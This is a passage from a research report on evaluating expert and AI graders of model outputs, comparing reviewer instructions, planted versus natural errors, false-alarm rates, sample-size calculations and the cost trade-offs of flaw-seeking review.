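The experiments partly agree with the human evidence. A cross-checking instruction helped AI reviewers find planted errors, much as a short security instruction helped human code reviewers find vulnerabilities. Both instructions directed reviewers' attention to problems that a general review often missed. A similar instruction would probably help expert graders, provided they know enough to recognize the errors.

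The effects of asking for an explanation or a fix are less likely to carry over to human experts, because writing a correction takes a person time and an AI model has no comparable reason to avoid the work. Crowdworkers were less likely to call a figure wrong when they had to enter the correct one, but GPT-4o was more likely to reject a program when it had to supply a fix. Adding such a request to a grading form could therefore make an AI reviewer stricter and a human expert more lenient.

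Long instructions may also work differently for human experts than for models. A model can process a 978-line prompt before every review, but some human code reviewers ignored even a short checklist. An expert would probably need much shorter instructions.

Rejecting an output if any reviewer finds a flaw should carry over to human experts more easily, because the increase in hits and false alarms comes from how the verdicts are combined. The size of the increase would depend on how often the experts make the same mistakes. Experts with different training may overlap less than repeated checks by one model, though human reviewers also tend to notice the same conspicuous problems. Each expert's complaints would still need checking, since the harshest reviewer could otherwise determine most of the verdicts.

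Developers could test instructions on AI reviewers before running an expensive human study. If a wording makes several models invent errors in sound outputs, a developer has good reason to revise it or watch for the same problem in people. A good result on models is weaker evidence, because models respond very differently to the same prompt.

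## Testing the instruction with expert graders and using the labels

A direct test would randomly assign experts in one field to different instructions and give them all the same mixture of flawed and sound outputs. The answer form, time limit, pay and information about how common flaws are would also stay the same, so that only the wording of the instructions could explain a difference. The experiment would be expensive, but most of its parts already exist, including the expert-checked solutions in *FindTheFlaws*.

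### Three groups of experts

All the experts could read the same opening text: "About one in three of these answers contains a serious error, meaning one that would mislead a person who relied on the answer. You have up to 45 minutes for each answer. Accept or reject it, rate your confidence from 1 to 6, and explain any rejection." Each group would then read one of three instructions.

| Group | Instruction |
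|---|---|
| Holistic | "Read the whole answer and decide whether it is acceptable overall." |
| Flaw-seeking | "Look for errors in the answer. Check for any statement that does not follow, is untrue, or is true but misleading." |
| Flaw-seeking with evidence | The flaw-seeking text, followed by "Support each error you report with something another expert could check, such as a source, a calculation or an input that makes the program fail." |

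The flaw-seeking wording resembles one that Recchia and colleagues gave to lawyers, doctors and Lojban speakers when building part of *FindTheFlaws*. All three groups could see the same few examples of serious and minor errors. In tests of AI translation evaluators, *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that detailed instructions without their examples worked worse than a much shorter version.

The third group would show whether requiring evidence discourages groundless complaints or whether the extra work makes experts let more errors pass. For a set of programming problems, Recchia and colleagues required evidence for both verdicts. Programmers who rejected a program had to supply an input that made it fail, and those who accepted it had to supply four that it handled correctly, so accepting wasn't the easy option. The expert baseline for this task caught 98% of flawed programs and rejected only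 1% of sound ones. But programs are unusually easy to test, so the requirement may explain little of this accuracy.

Experts may also react differently to information about how common errors are. In another part of *FindTheFlaws*, doctors evaluated GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, which the researchers had chosen so that 80% of the answers were wrong. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the doctors that the model got only 20% right. The one doctor who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%. The other doctors, who split the same questions among themselves, agreed with it 54% of the time both before and after. The doctors saw different questions before and after being told, so this is only weak evidence of the information's effect.

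Telling every group the same base rate of flaws keeps the flaw-seeking instruction from working merely by implying that flaws are common. The number of flawed outputs should also vary slightly between experts, so that an expert who has already rejected a third of the answers can't safely assume the rest are sound.

### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors are the easiest to score. McAleese and colleagues made theirs subtle by asking contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output, but they were less like the mistakes the model really makes. However, a test that used only bugs raters had already noticed would leave out the errors people tend to miss.

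Another option is to have experts check ordinary outputs thoroughly. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for 200 solutions to recent competition mathematics problems, written by three leading models of the time. The experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake. The work took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

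Giving each expert five planted and five natural errors would show whether the instruction helps equally with both. A developer should worry if it helps only with planted errors, because real outputs contain natural ones. The set should also include several types of error, because an instruction could look excellent on contradictions but useless on omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest type for both people and AI models to detect, since there is no faulty passage to notice.

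### Making sure that sound outputs are sound

The false-alarm rate is only as reliable as the evidence that the sound outputs have no serious errors, and one rater's approval isn't enough. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless" but in which their AI critic reported a problem. People who reviewed these answers with the critique confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, 6% got a similarly poor rating.

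*FindTheFlaws* has several sets with stronger checks. The table gives the number of solutions that Recchia and colleagues consider reliable enough to use.

| Subject | Flawed | Sound | Source of the errors | Check on the sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 191 | 191 | GPT-4 drafts, mostly revised by experts | Experts reviewed every step |
| Medicine | 160 | 62 | GPT-4's own mistakes | At least one of two doctors agreed with the exam's answer key |
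| Programming | 317 | 316 | Bugs inserted by GPT-4 | Test cases and two programmers |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 95 | 95 | Errors inserted by GPT-4 | The researchers' own review |

The labels in the medical set depend on the final answer, so a right answer with faulty reasoning still counts as sound. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither doctor agreed with the answer key. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the questions that experts find hardest, so results from the rest may be too optimistic.

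All these sets are public, so experts with internet access might find the answers, as some BMJ reviewers did when they searched for their test papers. A developer could avoid this by building a private set in the same way.

### Deciding what counts as a hit

In the medical set, the doctor whom Recchia and colleagues used as a baseline rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones. These rates are close to the 45% and 10% assumed for the holistic reviewers in the worked example. But the doctor named the same problem as the reference explanation for only 34% of the flawed answers.

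The main hit rate should therefore include only rejections that name the real error. Scorers should accept any description of the same mistake, because even well-informed reviewers can disagree about where an error begins. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed version of each science solution, the first error it identified matched the expert's only 79% of the time.

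Researchers should calculate d′ (how well reviewers tell flawed outputs from sound ones) from the plain rejection rates for both kinds of output, not from this stricter hit rate. The stricter rate counts a rejection of a flawed output only if the reviewer gave the right reason, while any rejection of a sound output counts as a false alarm. Using it would make a reviewer who rejected outputs at random appear to be worse than chance.

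Other experts should sort the complaints into serious, minor and groundless without knowing which instruction led to each one. McAleese and colleagues likewise hid the source of each critique from their raters, who agreed with one another more when they could read a description of the known bug. Before the sorting, an editor should reduce each complaint to a quoted passage and a one-sentence claim, because a long list of sources would reveal that a complaint came from the third group of reviewers.

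Some apparent false alarms will be real errors, as happened with AI reviewers of mathematical proofs. If the sorters confirm a serious error in an output that the researchers had labeled sound, the researchers should change the label for all three groups and record a miss for every expert who accepted the output. Rejecting an output over a minor blemish is still a false alarm, because the opening text defines what a serious error is. A clearer definition might prevent such rejections, so the researchers should count them separately from groundless complaints, which are mistakes about the output itself.

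### How many experts the test needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the two rates are a and b, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Judgments from the same expert are correlated, because some experts are harsher or more careful than others. If each expert gives m judgments and any two judgments from the same expert have a correlation of r, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. The table assumes r = 0.1.

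| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Difference to detect | 45% against 65% | 10% against 20% |
| Independent judgments per group | 94 | 196 |
| Outputs per expert | 10 flawed | 20 sound |
| Growth factor | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Actual judgments per group | about 180 | about 570 |
| Experts per group | 18 | 29 |

Each group needs 29 experts for the study to detect a doubling of the false-alarm rate. A study planned only around hits would have 18 per group and could easily miss that doubling. With 29, the study could also detect the same rise in hits for planted and natural errors separately, which would require 27 if each expert reviewed five errors of each kind.

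Three groups of 29 would complete 2,610 reviews. The doctors in the medical set spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. At that pace, the reviews would take about 1,260 hours, not including the time to sort complaints.

Doubling the sound outputs to 40 per expert would reduce the number of experts needed only from 29 to 25, and no number of outputs could reduce it below 20. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, which a small pilot study should check.

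To draw firm conclusions about all three pairs of groups, the researchers would need a larger sample of 38 experts per group, after a standard correction for making three comparisons. Showing that an instruction does not increase false alarms would take even more experts. If the true rate were 10% in both groups, ruling out a rise of five percentage points or more would require about 65 experts per group, even with a one-sided test.

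If all the experts reviewed the same 30 outputs, the results might depend on peculiarities of those ten flaws. It would be better to draw many different sets of 30 from a larger pool and give each set to one expert in every group. The groups would still see the same outputs, but the conclusions would rest on a wider range of errors.

### Comparing two models

Developers often use graders' verdicts to find out whether a new model makes fewer mistakes than an old one. The share of outputs that graders flag is pH + (1 − p)F, where p is the true share of flawed outputs. If H and F are the same for both models, the difference between the shares flagged is

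apparent difference = true difference × (H − F)

In the worked example, H − F is 0.35 under the holistic instruction and 0.45 under the flaw-seeking one. If one model produces flawed outputs 10% of the time and another 20%, the ten-point difference appears as 3.5 points under the holistic instruction and 4.5 under the flaw-seeking one. Both instructions rank the models correctly but understate the difference between them by more than half.

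The flaw-seeking instruction produces a larger apparent difference between the models, but its additional flags also add random variation, so it doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed here. By the same sample-size formula, a developer would need about 1,650 outputs from each model to detect the difference under the holistic instruction and about 1,680 under the flaw-seeking one. With perfect graders, about 200 would be enough.

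The comparison can be misleading if one model's errors are harder to see. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 AI models check one another's answers. When stronger models wrote the answers, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones but accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Human experts may differ, but a stronger model's mistakes could plausibly be harder for them to notice too.

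Suppose flaw-seeking reviewers catch 70% of an old model's errors but only 50% of a new model's, with a false-alarm rate of 25% for both. If 20% of the old model's outputs are flawed, reviewers will flag 34% of them. They would flag the same share of the new model's outputs if 36% of those were flawed, so the new model could make considerably more mistakes than the old one and still appear better.

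Differences in false alarms can be just as harmful. In one case in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two AI judges checked two models' reasoning on biology questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. This happened mainly because both judges rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1–3% of Qwen 2.5's. Correcting the results with error rates measured only on Qwen 2.5 increased Gemma 3's apparent deficit to 33 and 22 points.

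A safer method makes an estimate for each model from a sample of its own outputs whose true status is known, and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining outputs only to adjust that estimate. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is poor. In the biology case, this method put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

It is unknown whether a flaw-seeking instruction would make reviewers' hit rates for two models more equal. It might, if it got experts to check the substance of a polished answer. The experiment could test this by including outputs from a weaker and a stronger model, but detecting a difference in the instruction's effect between the models would require about four times as many judgments as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

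### Scoring ordinary raters against the labels

A developer who uses the experts' verdicts as reference labels might score ordinary raters by how often they match those labels. This can rank a careless rater above an accurate one. In the worked example, a rater who accepted everything without reading it would agree with the holistic experts on 865 of the 1,000 outputs, while a perfect rater would agree with them on 855.

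In general, the perfect rater scores higher only if the experts catch more than half of the flaws, whatever their false-alarm rate. This is because the two raters differ only on the flawed outputs, where the perfect rater agrees with the expert on each hit and the careless rater agrees on each miss. With the flaw-seeking instruction's hit rate of 70%, the perfect rater would agree with the labels on 745 outputs and the careless rater on 705.

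Even if the experts' flags were checked and the false ones removed, the careless rater would still agree with the holistic labels on more outputs than the perfect rater would (955 versus 945). With checked flaw-seeking labels, the perfect rater would agree on 970 outputs and the careless rater on 930. This is a good argument for flaw-seeking labels when a developer has the resources to check the flags, although there would be 295 to check instead of 135.

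Averaging a rater's agreement on the outputs the experts flagged with their agreement on those the experts accepted can also help. Against the holistic labels, the perfect rater then scores about 63% and the careless rater 50%. Real raters will probably miss many of the same subtle errors as the experts, which makes their agreement look better under any of these scores.

### When the extra false alarms are worth accepting

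Let M be the cost of missing a flaw and A the cost of a false alarm. If the flaw-seeking instruction raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF, it is worth using when

p × ΔH × M > (1 − p) × ΔF × A

The left side is the expected saving per output from catching more flaws, and the right side is the expected cost of more false alarms. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

M / A > [(1 − p) / p] × (ΔF / ΔH)

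In the worked example, hits rise by 25 points and false alarms by 15. The table shows how much worse a missed flaw has to be than a false alarm for the instruction to be worthwhile.

| True share of flawed outputs | A missed flaw must cost at least |
|---|---|
| 2% | 29 times as much |
| 10% | 5.4 times as much |
| 37.5% | the same |
| 50% | 0.6 times as much |

An instruction that suits today's model may therefore be a poor choice for a better model. If the share of flawed outputs fell from 10% to 2%, the flaw-seeking instruction would be worth using only for mistakes that are very harmful if missed, such as a wrong drug dose.

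Any extra time the experts take belongs on the right side of the first formula. Suppose that 10% of outputs are flawed, that missing a flaw costs $500, and that an engineer can dismiss a false alarm for $20. The flaw-seeking instruction then saves $12.50 per output in missed flaws and adds $2.70 in false alarms, a net gain of $9.80. If experts cost $100 an hour, the gain would disappear if the instruction added about six minutes per output.

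### Searching first and judging afterwards

Experts could also look for errors first and then decide whether what they found makes the output unacceptable. This would let them list weak suspicions without having to reject the output because of them. The translation protocol Error Span Annotation (ESA) already works this way.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on English-to-German translations. A separate, more thorough MQM evaluation agreed better with the annotators' final scores than with scores calculated from their error marks. Annotators' median times per passage averaged 34 seconds, compared with 49 seconds for MQM.

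As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA annotators marked the damaged passage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM annotators. But ESA annotators gave the damaged translation a lower overall score than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for scores calculated from MQM marks. When giving overall scores, ESA annotators apparently took account of problems they had not marked. However, random words are much easier to notice than subtle errors, and no group from the same pool gave scores without marking errors first, so we can't tell from this study how much searching for errors contributed.

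For expert graders, the benefit would depend on how well they reconsider their own complaints. Suppose that in the first step they find 70% of flaws and complain about 25% of sound outputs, as in the worked example. If they then uphold 95% of the correct complaints and 40% of the groundless ones, they will reject about 66% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. They would then catch many more flaws than under the holistic instruction, with the same false-alarm rate.

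Experts may be reluctant to drop a complaint they have just written down, or searching for flaws may leave them with a bad impression of the whole output. Defining the final verdict clearly could help. *Contrastive ESA* ties its scores to the work a translation still needs, from little or no proofreading at the top of the scale to a major rewrite near the bottom. Graders could similarly decide whether a user could rely on the answer as is, would need to correct it first, or should discard it. Testing this in the same experiment would require a fourth group of about 29 experts.
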